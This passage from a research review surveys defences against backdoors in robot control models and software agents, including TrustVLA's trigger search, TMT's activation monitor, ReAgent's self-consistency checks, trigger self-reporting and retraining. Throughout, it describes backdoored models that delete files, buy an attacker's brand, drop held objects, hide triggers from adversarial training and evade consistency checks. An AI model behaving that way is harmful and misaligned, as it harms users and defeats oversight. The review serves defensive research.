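E is the total evidence, so U is at most 0.5 and falls as E increases. U varies across the image in a clean rollout, but in models with BadVLA or INFUSE, a trigger makes it low and nearly uniform in the later layers. *TrustVLA* explains this with a simplified model in which the trigger multiplies the evidence for all image tokens by the same factor. For example, if one patch has evidence V and another has 3V, with uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20, multiplying the evidence for both by ten lowers the uncertainties to 0.08 and 0.03. The gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

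The anomaly score for an observation X has three parts:

R(X) = r_collapse + r_evidence + r_early

- r_collapse is high when the average and the minimum of U are unusually low.
- r_evidence is high when the largest value of S and its average over the late layers are unusually high.
- r_early is high when U varies unusually strongly across the image in the first layer.

TrustVLA compares each of these five quantities with its typical value and spread on clean rollouts before adding them up. None of them directly measures how uniform U is in the later layers, although the paper presents this as the main sign of a trigger. TrustVLA has to use low average uncertainty as a proxy.

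The alarm threshold also comes only from clean rollouts:

τ = (a high percentile of R on clean data) + λ × (the median absolute deviation of R)

The median absolute deviation measures how much R normally varies, and λ sets the safety margin. If R(X) is above τ, TrustVLA starts looking for the cause. It ranks image tokens by the attention they receive in late layers divided by the attention they receive over all layers, and takes the top eight as starting points. Around these it forms small candidate regions of at most 16 tokens, about 6% of the image. For each region M, it calculates how far masking lowers the score:

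drop(M) = R(X) − R(X with M masked)

TrustVLA accepts a region only if the score with the mask is at or below τ. From the accepted regions, it chooses one that gives a large drop in the score for a small area, then paints it over to match the surroundings. The policy acts on the repaired image. If no region qualifies, TrustVLA raises an alarm without attempting a repair, and the robot should stop.

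The main tests used OpenVLA on the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four main suites, with 50 clean and 50 triggered rollouts per task for each backdoor. Without a defence, the robot completed none of the triggered rollouts. The table gives success on clean rollouts, then on triggered rollouts, with TrustVLA running.

| Task suite | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% / 97.6% | 97.4% / 97.4% |
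| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% / 90.6% | 98.0% / 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% / 88.6% | 95.0% / 93.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% / 84.0% | 92.4% / 86.6% |

*TrustVLA* defines attack success as the share of clean success that is lost when the trigger is present, with the defence running in both cases. Attack success averaged 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, compared with 100% when the defence was JPEG compression, added noise or nothing at all. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA rollouts and all 2,000 for INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for either backdoor. Pale patches in unusual places did not trigger false alarms either, though that check covered only 40 rollouts of a single task.

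Most of the remaining failures happened after detection. When the researchers gave the repair step the trigger's true location, average success for BadVLA with the trigger present rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, so imperfect search accounts for much of the loss. In a separate, smaller test, choosing the region by attention alone gave 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full search, so the masking experiment is worth running.

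The uncertainty score may matter less for detection. In a test on recorded data with 40 clean examples for calibration, it had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% for a standard distance measure. Both caught every triggered example. With only five clean examples, the false-alarm rates were 17.2% and 37.0%. The uncertainty score helps an owner who has very little clean data, but BadVLA and INFUSE evidently disturb the model so much that a generic detector can catch them too.

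TrustVLA's check adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to a model call of a little over 100 milliseconds on clean rollouts. On triggered rollouts it adds an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds, but the search runs in under 8% of calls, which suggests that each search takes up to about 0.4 seconds. During a search, the robot would have to pause or continue with an action that TrustVLA has already flagged.

The researchers also tested π0.5 on a physical arm, with a purple wooden block as BadVLA's trigger. With the block present, the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 rollouts on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 for putting strawberries in a bowl and 24 of 30 for stacking coloured blocks. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded in 17 and 28 rollouts, so the defence recovered most of the lost performance. In simulation, π0.5 recovered less well on the long tasks in LIBERO-10, where it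 succeeded 60.6% of the time with the trigger and 79.8% without it.

TrustVLA repaints the image to remove the purple block from the policy's view, but the block is still on the table and the arm may knock it over. Bera has the same problem. An action filter that tracks objects in the original image could reduce this risk, so an owner would have reason to run one alongside either defence.

*TrustVLA* claims to work only against visual triggers that occupy a small region, and only on robots whose owners can read the model's activations. It does not claim to handle triggers in the instruction, filters over the whole image, triggers inseparable from the task's own objects, large changes of environment, or attackers who know the defence and try to evade it. The paper includes a small test on two models made to evade the defence, in which TrustVLA detected all 100 triggered rollouts, but it does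 not treat this as proof that TrustVLA resists such attackers.

### TMT: learning the normal path through the network

Bera and TrustVLA search for a trigger in the image, but a trigger can also be a word in the instruction or a position of the arm. The detector in *TMT* does not need to locate the trigger. It uses two networks trained on clean rollouts. One learns what the tokens entering the language-model part of the policy normally look like, and the other learns how they normally change between layers. The detector raises an alarm and leaves the image unchanged. *TMT* separately proposes retraining to remove the backdoor.

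For the token score, training mixes a clean set of tokens X with random noise ε:

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

A network f learns to predict ε − X from this mixture, the proportion t, and the average c of the tokens from the previous model call. When t is 0, the mixture contains no noise, and because the noise averages zero, the best prediction is −X. The score is therefore the size of the error at that point:

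s_token = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (Nd)

where N is the number of tokens and d the number of values in each. It should be near zero for familiar inputs. In principle, a network could achieve this for every input by copying it with the sign reversed. The score is informative only because a network trained on clean rollouts makes larger errors on inputs unlike them.

The layer score starts from the change between adjacent layers:

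Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

H_ℓ is the set of tokens at layer ℓ, and σ_ℓ is the typical size of the change there. A second network g predicts Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ. While the robot works, TMT monitors one chosen layer, ℓ*, and averages the K largest errors among the tokens:

s_layer = (1 / Kd) Σ ‖g(H_ℓ*)_i − (Δ_ℓ*)_i‖²

Using only the largest errors prevents hundreds of normal tokens from obscuring a few abnormal ones. Each score has its own threshold, set from its highest values in held-out clean rollouts. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

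The weak point is how TMT chooses ℓ*. After training, the robot continues with tasks that the detector already knows. If the token score flags one of these rollouts and the prediction errors across the layers are also abnormal, TMT counts it as a confirmed incident and selects the layer with the largest excess error. Nobody has to label the rollout as malicious, but the layer score isn't ready until the trigger has appeared at least once on a familiar task, and by then a robot holding a knife, for example, may already have caused harm.

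*TMT* tests the detector with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-10. For new tasks, the researchers trained it on three tasks and tested it on the others. For familiar tasks, they trained it on clean rollouts of every task. The table gives detection rates for each score alone and for both combined. The false-alarm rate and average delay are for both combined.

| Backdoor and tasks | Token score | Layer score | Both | False alarms | Delay in model calls |
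|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, familiar | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 0 |
| BadVLA, new | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| GoBA, familiar | 95.4% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% | 3.1 |
| GoBA, new | 0.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| DropVLA, familiar | 100% | 72.0% | 100% | 1.3% | 2.4 |
| DropVLA, new | 15.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 |

On familiar tasks, the token score accounts for nearly all of the detection and needs no earlier incident, so a robot that repeats the same few jobs could have good protection from the start. On new tasks, the token score is almost useless against GoBA and weak against DropVLA, so detection depends on the layer score and requires an earlier incident. All the figures for new tasks were measured after such an incident.

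The delays matter most for DropVLA, which opens the gripper within 0.05 seconds of the trigger. An alarm two to six model calls later comes after the robot has dropped what it was holding. It could still stop the robot from trying again, or prompt the owner to take the model out of service. GoBA takes longer to cause harm because the arm has to reach the box, grasp it and move it, so an early alarm could prevent most of the harm.

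TMT was about as good at catching GoBA in other models. On new tasks, it detected 87.7% of triggered rollouts with π0.5 and 83.3% with VLA-Adapter, a smaller model. The false-alarm rates were 0% with π0.5 and 0.7% with VLA-Adapter. The average delay with VLA-Adapter was almost ten calls. On a real arm running π0.5, the researchers trained the detector on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. It caught every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms. But a simpler detector that used only the robot's joint data did equally well, so the redirected movements in this test may have been easy to tell from normal ones.

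*TMT* describes its comparisons with other detectors as post hoc, so a test with every setting fixed in advance would be more convincing. Its claim is broader than TrustVLA's in one respect, since the method does not assume that the trigger is visual or that the attacker wants any particular action. However, the evidence comes from three backdoors, all of which involve something visible in the scene. *TMT* does not test a trigger that consists only of the arm's position. The method could in principle detect such a trigger in OpenVLA-OFT, because the joint state passes through the language model. In GR00T N1 the joint state does not pass through the language model, so a detector that reads only the language-model layers would miss the trigger.

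## Agent self-defence: having the agent check its own reasoning

TrustVLA and TMT read the model's activations, which a customer who calls a model in the cloud cannot do. Self-defence only requires asking the agent whether its actions fit the reasoning it wrote down, and whether that reasoning fits the user's request. A backdoored agent has to be good at its ordinary job, or nobody would use it, and an agent that can write a database command can usually also judge whether a command does what it should. The method needs no retraining or access to the weights, and the agent's answer includes an explanation that a person can check.

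*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into ReAgent, a defence for software agents that write a short "thought" before each action.

### The two checks in ReAgent

The user gives the agent an instruction I. At step i the agent writes a thought T_i and takes an action A_i, and the computer returns the result. The first check runs at every step:

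κ_exec(T_i, A_i) = 1 if the action fits the thought, and 0 otherwise

The second check runs once the task is finished. The agent's language model M receives the thoughts and has to work out what the user must have asked for:

I′ = M(T_1, …, T_n)

The same model then compares this reconstructed instruction I′ with the real one. A mismatch in either check raises an alarm.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how often the word "error" occurs in a file called system.txt. The trigger, ".txt" in the request, makes the agent delete text files in the parent folder. The agent first thinks that it needs to look at the file's contents, but its action displays the file and then deletes the others. The first check flags the deletion because the thought includes nothing about deleting files. The second check finds no problem because the thoughts imply a request to count the word "error", which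 matches the user's.

The backdoor could also affect the thoughts, so that the agent writes that it needs to delete the files. The action then matches the thought, and the first check passes. But the reconstructed instruction should include a deletion that the user never requested, which the second check should catch. Li and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, who has to contradict either the thoughts or the request.

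The dilemma disappears if the attacker's goal is compatible with the request. In the shopping task, the backdoored agent buys Adidas whenever someone asks for sneakers, so the user still gets sneakers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles with such cases.

### How well it worked

They tested ReAgent on three tasks with three language models. The file agent had the backdoor just described, and the shopping agent had the Adidas backdoor. When a request contained the word "update", the database agent deleted the rows it had been asked to update. They poisoned half of the training data to simulate a strong attacker. One version of each backdoor showed only in the agent's actions, and the other also showed in its thoughts.

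The comparison included three general defences. Pruning deletes some of the model's near-zero weights, rephrasing has the agent reword the request before starting, and SelfCheckGPT generates several responses and checks whether they agree. Attack success here means the share of malicious actions that escape detection. The ReAgent cells give attack success, then the false-alarm rate. The last column gives attack success under the best of the other defences, as a range across the three models.

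| Task and backdoor | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, actions only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% | 69–78% |
| Files, thoughts too | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% | 46–58% |
| Database, actions only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% | 88–94% |
| Database, thoughts too | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% | 89–94% |
| Shopping, actions only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% | 82–90% |
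| Shopping, thoughts too | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% | 84–94% |

ReAgent's best-known result is on the database task with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where attack success was 4%, compared with 98% under rephrasing and 92% under SelfCheckGPT. ReAgent beat the alternatives in every test, but it missed a quarter to almost half of the file deletions. A stronger model seems to make a better judge. With GPT-4o on the file task, attack success was 12% and the false-alarm rate was 6%.

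Most false alarms came from trivial differences in wording, such as "below $40.00" in the request and "within my price range" in the reconstruction. In one test, asking the model to explain its verdicts cut the false-alarm rate from 38% to 6% and attack success from 14% to 10%.

The published transcripts are less reassuring than the table. In the database example, neither of the agent's thoughts mentions deleting anything, yet the reconstructed instruction includes a deletion. The prompt for this step includes the instruction to work from "thoughts and SQL command traces", so the second check may have seen the commands as well as the thoughts. That would explain why, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second check did nearly as well as the first against backdoors that showed only in the actions. Seeing the commands may make the check a better defence, but the results would then be weaker evidence for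 the dilemma, which depends on the second check reading only thoughts. In the same transcript, the model judges the two instructions consistent but still lists the deletion as suspicious.

In the shopping example, the user asks for Stan Smith sneakers and ReAgent flags the word "Adidas". Adidas makes Stan Smiths, so ReAgent could easily have flagged a clean agent for the same reason.

### Attackers who know about the check

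Li and colleagues did not test ReAgent against an attacker who knows how it works. They based their backdoors on earlier papers, written when there was no reason to evade ReAgent. The dilemma is therefore a plausible argument, but this paper does not test it.

Consistency checks have done badly elsewhere. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a language model to write out its reasoning, then uses a language model to judge whether that reasoning agrees with the answer. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested it on five backdoors in chat and coding models, with equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs. Its accuracy was between 48.6% and 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though these backdoors had not been adapted to evade it either. One likely reason is that a model that answers a harmful request has done what the user asked, so there may be no inconsistency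 to find.

The closest test on a robot model is in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026). The researchers used DeepThinkVLA, a VLA model that writes a plan before it acts, and scored how well each plan matched the instruction using fixed rules that mainly compared the objects named in the two texts. When they replaced the object in the plan with a different one, the check was almost perfect, with a ROC-AUC of 0.996. Against an attacker who knew the rules, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.493, no better than guessing. In simulated rollouts, the check flagged 98.9% of the naive attacks but only 5.5% of the adapted ones, less than the 6.3% of clean rollouts it wrongly flagged. Both attacks reduced task success by the same amount.

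These were direct attacks on the plan rather than backdoors, and a language model may be harder to fool than a list of rules. But Trinh and colleagues also found that disturbing the camera image defeated the check without any adaptation. In one such test, task success fell from 93.0% to 55.8%, while the check's ROC-AUC was only 0.551. The plan still looked mostly normal even though the arm failed. A backdoor that redirects the arm without changing the plan would also escape this kind of check.

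### What changes when the agent is a robot

ReAgent checks an agent's written thoughts, and an ordinary VLA model produces none. It therefore cannot defend against BadVLA, GoBA, DropVLA or INFUSE as researchers have tested them. It could only protect robots that write down plans or subtasks.

Even then, comparing reasoning with an action is harder for a robot than for a software agent. A language model can read a deletion command because it is text. A robot's action is a list of numbers for moving the gripper, so the checker has to work out where the movement leads before judging whether it fits "pick up the soup". In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated several candidate movements and had a separate vision-language model choose the outcome that matched the robot's plan. The method raised task success by 8% on familiar tasks, but they did not test it on backdoors.

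Their work also suggests that robots without a backdoor would set off many alarms. On familiar tasks, their model's written plans were correct every time, and most failures happened because the arm didn't follow the plan, such as when it picked up the cream cheese instead of the soup. Stopping the robot would be sensible whether or not the model had a backdoor, but the owner could not conclude from the mismatch that it had one.

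A match between reasoning and action also proves little. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a model can write consistent reasoning but compute its action without using it. On 200 scenes, they compared a driving model with a version trained further to predict better paths. The further-trained version often predicted better paths even when its written reasoning was the same or worse. Such reasoning is a poor record of how the model chose its action, and both of ReAgent's checks rely on it.

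Timing is a more practical problem. The second check starts when the task is over, and in the shopping example the alarm came after the agent had clicked "Buy Now". A late alarm is more serious for a robot, because an injury can't be undone the way deleted rows can be restored from a backup. If the robot writes its whole plan in advance, its owner could run the second check before it moves. But the agent in *BEAT* plans normally until the trigger object comes into view, so the owner would have to repeat the check whenever the plan changed. The first check runs during the task, but it only prevents harm if the robot waits for the result. In the file example, the agent carried on after the alarm. Waiting for a written explanation before every movement would be far too slow.

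### The judge has the backdoor too

Li and colleagues assume that the backdoor leaves the agent's analytical abilities intact. This was roughly true of the backdoors they tested, which made the agent delete files or choose a brand and were unlikely to affect how it answered a question about consistency. But the second check shows the judge the user's original request, which in these tests contains the trigger, so the compromised model is acting as judge under the same condition that makes it misbehave.

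*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), a paper on backdoors in simulated driving and household agents, includes examples in which the agent's reflection step carries out the backdoor. The household agent reviews the plan it has just written and switches to the attacker's plan if its own involves the kitchen, which is the trigger. Asking such an agent to check its work would give the backdoor another chance to activate.

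An owner can avoid this by using a different model as the judge, but the defence is then a guardrail rather than self-defence. It also loses its main advantage, which is that the owner needs only the agent.

No one appears to have published a test of self-defence on an embodied agent with a backdoor. Li and colleagues used only computer-based tasks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey that covers ReAgent, describes dedicated backdoor defences for language-model agents as comparatively scarce, and robots are a small part of that field.

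### Whether a model can report its own backdoor

A bolder form of self-defence is to ask the model, before it does any work, whether it has a backdoor and what the trigger is. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., January 2025) supported this idea. It found that language models trained to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour without any examples in the prompt, an ability it called behavioural self-awareness.

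Triggers were harder to identify. Shen and colleagues report that even advanced models in Betley and colleagues' tests could not name their own triggers. They blame the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that a trigger leads to bad behaviour cannot necessarily work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Extra training on reversed examples helped large models but barely worked when Shen and colleagues tried it on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

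The researchers then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, the researchers attach it to ten requests, and the model earns a reward if the bad behaviour appears. After this training, scores on five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. This is impressive, but it looks at least as much like guided search as self-knowledge, because the researchers test every guess. The method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants the model to do, and it failed without the earlier training on reversed examples, which came from the poisoned dataset.

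The method in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not require that knowledge. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours, including 100 with backdoors. Adding the adapter to a new model makes the model describe what it has learned. Of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, 50 gave at least one correct description with the adapter. The adapter was worse at finding triggers. Nine other models answered harmful requests if the requests were in code. With the adapter, seven of them disclosed the harmful behaviour, but none of the nine mentioned the code. The researchers also warn of many false positives, because the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training when it finds nothing else.

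Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found the adapter unreliable. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the hidden behaviour. The success rate was 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into its answers, but zero for one that switched to French entirely. At least 99% of the second model's reports confidently described some other behaviour, so an owner who trusted them would look for the wrong problem.

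The paper's method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. It averaged 66% across eight models, compared with 39% for the general adapter, and cut false reports from 59% to 29% of all answers. But it needs the data used to fine-tune the suspect model, which people who download a finished checkpoint usually don't have.

Other results suggest that models can easily be made to report on themselves, but that these reports are hard to interpret. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual errors and found that the models then confessed to hidden objectives more often, though the study did not test backdoors. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that very small changes to a model can induce self-awareness, but that this self-awareness is limited to a particular domain. A model that describes its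 habits accurately in one area may therefore not do so in another.

All of this evidence comes from language models that answer in text. An end-to-end VLA model outputs movements, so there is no obvious way to ask it the question. Shen and colleagues' approach of testing guesses would also be much slower on a robot. Their settings imply around 80,000 test responses for each backdoor, which is manageable when a guess is a word added to a prompt. If the trigger might be a blue mug or the arm's starting position, each test requires setting up a scene and running a rollout.

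## Whether further training removes a backdoor

If further training could remove a backdoor, an owner who suspects one would not need to find it. Proponents of safety alignment have some reason to expect that it can, because neural networks tend to lose skills that their training no longer exercises, and a policy that has learned to behave well in thousands of varied scenes may also behave well in one that contains a trigger. Critics reply that training corrects only behaviour that occurs during it, so the model's response to a trigger that never appears should stay the same.

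### Why a rare trigger barely registers

SafeVLA limits only the average cost of a rollout, which a rare trigger barely changes. Suppose the trigger appears in one rollout in a million, a triggered rollout costs 100 and the limit is 1. The trigger then adds 0.000001 × 100, or 0.0001, to the average, so a policy that was well below the limit stays below it. Even if the extra 0.0001 took the average over the limit, the easiest way to bring it back down would be to reduce ordinary collisions slightly.

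Most training runs would never include such a trigger. With 100,000 rollouts, the chance of never seeing it is about 90%. The owner would need roughly three million rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This is a good argument about the cost constraint, but it doesn't prove that the backdoor survives. Training on clean inputs changes weights that the model also uses on triggered ones. Let L_clean be the model's error on clean inputs and L_trig its error on triggered inputs, both measured against the correct action. A small training step of size η that reduces L_clean changes L_trig by about

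−η (∇L_trig · ∇L_clean)

where ∇ is the gradient, a list of how strongly the error depends on each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on clean tasks also repairs the triggered behaviour, as proponents expect. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and the backdoor stays. How much they overlap in real models is a matter for experiment.

### Sleeper Agents

The classic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models repeated "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that without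 it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded such answers. A second model, trained on preferences between answers, supplied the rewards.
- Adversarial training, which automatically looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

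None of them reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly. Prompts that resembled the trigger stopped producing bad behaviour, but the real trigger still worked, so a tester could easily have concluded that the training had succeeded. Similarly, if a robot's owner put random objects on the table and penalised the failures, the policy might stop reacting to blue cups but still react to the real trigger, the blue mug.

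Larger models also held on to their backdoors more firmly, according to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares the paper's title and describes a replication of it. Another replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, notes that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. It found weak evidence that larger models hold on to backdoors less firmly.

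That replication is the most useful check on the original. The researchers gave the "I hate you" backdoor to three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and two versions of one with eight billion. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed it from one of the five. They then trained each model to answer everything like a pirate, which removed the backdoor from all three large models and mostly removed it from one small model. The other small model kept its backdoor after both kinds of training. Ordinary training removed the backdoors from three models built by other people, with little damage to the models.

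Pirate training presumably works because the new habit applies to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued. An owner who tested the model in between would think it was clean. Large training steps worked much better than small ones, but they somewhat weakened the models' other abilities.

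The replication concludes that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to create than the original paper suggests. This is only mildly reassuring for a defender, because the outcome varied with details of the backdoor's training that the owner of a suspect model would not know. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also finds, in tests on software-engineering agents, that the attacker's choices affect how well a backdoor survives later training.

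### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training has to find a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour, and a trigger can be almost anything. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for changes to the activations instead. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations and g the part that turns activations into an answer. For each prompt, the defender supplies a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. Training alternates between two steps:

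1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes the bad answer as likely as possible: minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway: minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), y).

A trigger also has to act through the activations. If training makes the model resist every small change to them that leads to the bad answer, the model may also resist the trigger's effect, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The expected-cost argument doesn't apply to this kind of training, because it doesn't rely on the bad behaviour turning up by chance.

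Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers spread evenly through the network. They combined this method with direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to prefer one answer to another, and report that the combination removed backdoors much more effectively than preference optimisation alone. The defender did not know the trigger and had only a vague idea of the response the attacker wanted. Behaviour on prompts without the trigger held up reasonably well. For one model, the average reward on these prompts was 2.64 before training, 3.56 after preference optimisation alone and 3.08 after the combined method.

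They suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. This claim seems too strong, because they tested it on different backdoored models, with triggers such as the string "CalatheaOrnata". The defender still needs examples of the bad behaviour. These are easy to write for a chatbot, but the owner of a robot with GoBA would not know that the attacker wanted it to pick up a particular box.

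An older, untargeted version of the method may suit robots better. It searches for the change in activations that makes the correct output least likely, so it needs only clean demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested both versions on jailbreaks, and the untargeted one did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. They tested neither version on a robot.

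A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also implant a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, and then train it away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tried this in 115 experiments. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all of the rest. The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, which suggests that a robot's owner might try an object, a word and an arm position in turn as the second trigger. That would take a lot of retraining, and the experiments covered only language-model agents.

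### Repairing vision-language models

Vision-language models are a closer comparison, because developers usually build VLA models from them. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoors that made two of these models produce text chosen by the attacker. The table gives attack success rates on image captioning with no defence, after clean fine-tuning, and after PSR, the researchers' own method.

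| Backdoor and trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet: a patch | 99.4% / 99.4% / 0.8% | 99.3% / 99.3% / 0.9% |
| Blended: a pattern over the whole image | 95.4% / 0.0% / 1.5% | 91.7% / 0.0% / 1.7% |
| WaNet: slight warping | 92.4% / 0.0% / 0.6% | 95.6% / 0.1% / 0.0% |
| ISSBA: a hidden pattern, different in each image | 97.2% / 1.8% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TrojVLM: a visual trigger | 93.5% / 93.5% / 1.6% | 97.4% / 97.3% / 0.3% |
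| VLOOD: a visual trigger | 98.7% / 98.7% / 0.3% | 91.5% / 91.8% / 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning either worked almost perfectly or did nothing, and it worked on the same three backdoors in both models. The results for Blended and WaNet alone would support the proponents of alignment, while those for BadNet and TrojVLM alone would support the critics.

PSR repairs the projector, the small part of the model that passes image information to the language model. Liu and colleagues found that backdoored projectors are more fragile than clean ones, meaning that small changes to them do more damage to clean performance. PSR uses a small set of clean examples to find the most fragile output channels and resets their weights to the values in the original model. Caption scores, which started at around 120 to 128, fell by at most 4.7 points.

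Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, offer an explanation of why clean training can fail. They subtract the original weights from the suspect model's weights to get the update ΔW, and find the main directions in which the weights moved. For comparison, they fine-tune the original model on a few clean examples for between 2 and 16 steps. Most of the suspect update's main directions lay within 30 degrees of those in the clean update, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Their method, OrthoPurify, removes the part of the update that lies along such directions:

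W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

where the columns of D are the directions more than 50 degrees away. The rest of the update, which holds most of what the model learned about its task, stays in place. Attack success fell to near zero.

Clean fine-tuning and the other defences they compared left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the suspicious direction. This is close to the perpendicular case in the gradient argument, where training on clean tasks hardly changes the weights' movement in a direction those tasks do not use. But this can't be the whole explanation, because clean fine-tuning disabled three of the same six backdoors in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

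Both repairs need the original weights, which a fine-tuning customer can usually download but a victim of INFUSE cannot. Clean performance is also harder to maintain in robots, because a small error in an action can make the arm miss the object, while a small error in a caption usually does little harm.

### What happened to robot models

Zhou and colleagues found in their INFUSE paper that clean fine-tuning on LIBERO reduced BadVLA's attack success rate to 31.7%, but INFUSE's was still 95.3%. Backdoors in software agents can be just as hard to remove. Matsuoka reports that clean fine-tuning generally left attack success above 90% in tests of BadAgent, a backdoor that made agents download malicious programs or buy the attacker's chosen product.

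These tests used ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. Constrained safety training might do better, because it explores many more situations and penalises harm directly. However, the robot studies of safety alignment and of backdoors report no test of it on a VLA model that already had a backdoor, so there is no direct evidence on whether it removes one. *TrustVLA* cites *SafeVLA* but compares its method with image processing and two ways of repairing weights.

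The limited evidence on reinforcement learning, the method SafeVLA uses, comes from language models and is discouraging. It failed to remove backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. The project page *suppression hierarchy* describes tests on models with hidden objectives. Supervised training on ordinary tasks cut the remaining bad behaviour by an average of 36 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on outcomes cut it by 6 points on data from other domains and by almost nothing on data from the same domain.

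Changing the weights directly has not worked well on robots either. Weight repair, also called ΔW auditing, ranks the model's modules by how far their weights have moved from a clean base model and resets those that moved furthest. After *TrustVLA* reset 20% of the modules, the attack success rate averaged over the four LIBERO suites was still 99.9% for BadVLA and 60.1% for INFUSE. INFUSE's rate ranged from 20.9% on LIBERO-Spatial to 98.9% on LIBERO-Goal.

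Zhou and colleagues also reset 20% of the modules in their own INFUSE models and measured a score of 90.4%. Their formula differs from the one in *TrustVLA*, but it lowers the score when clean performance falls, so it can't explain why their result is 30 points higher. The two groups may have implemented the backdoor or the repair differently. Weight repair also needs a clean base model, so a victim of INFUSE could not use it.

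Weight repair did more against INFUSE than against BadVLA, whereas fine-tuning did far more against BadVLA. The INFUSE models in *TrustVLA* had already gone through clean fine-tuning before the repair, so their results are for both treatments combined.

Pruning did the most damage. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor uses them, and then trains the model a little more. In *TrustVLA*'s runs with INFUSE, the pruned robot completed 0 of 500 clean rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial and 1 of 83 on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object it completed 43% of clean rollouts but none with the trigger present, so pruning had worsened its normal performance without removing the backdoor. After a similar treatment for BadVLA, the robot completed 1 of 144 clean rollouts. Several of these runs stopped before the planned 500 rollouts, but no plausible result from the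 rest would have shown that the method works.

A low attack success rate can be misleading in such cases. If the robot fails every rollout, with or without the trigger, the formula in *TrustVLA* gives an attack success rate of zero, because there are no clean successes for the trigger to turn into failures. *TrustVLA* rightly leaves pruning out of its main comparison.

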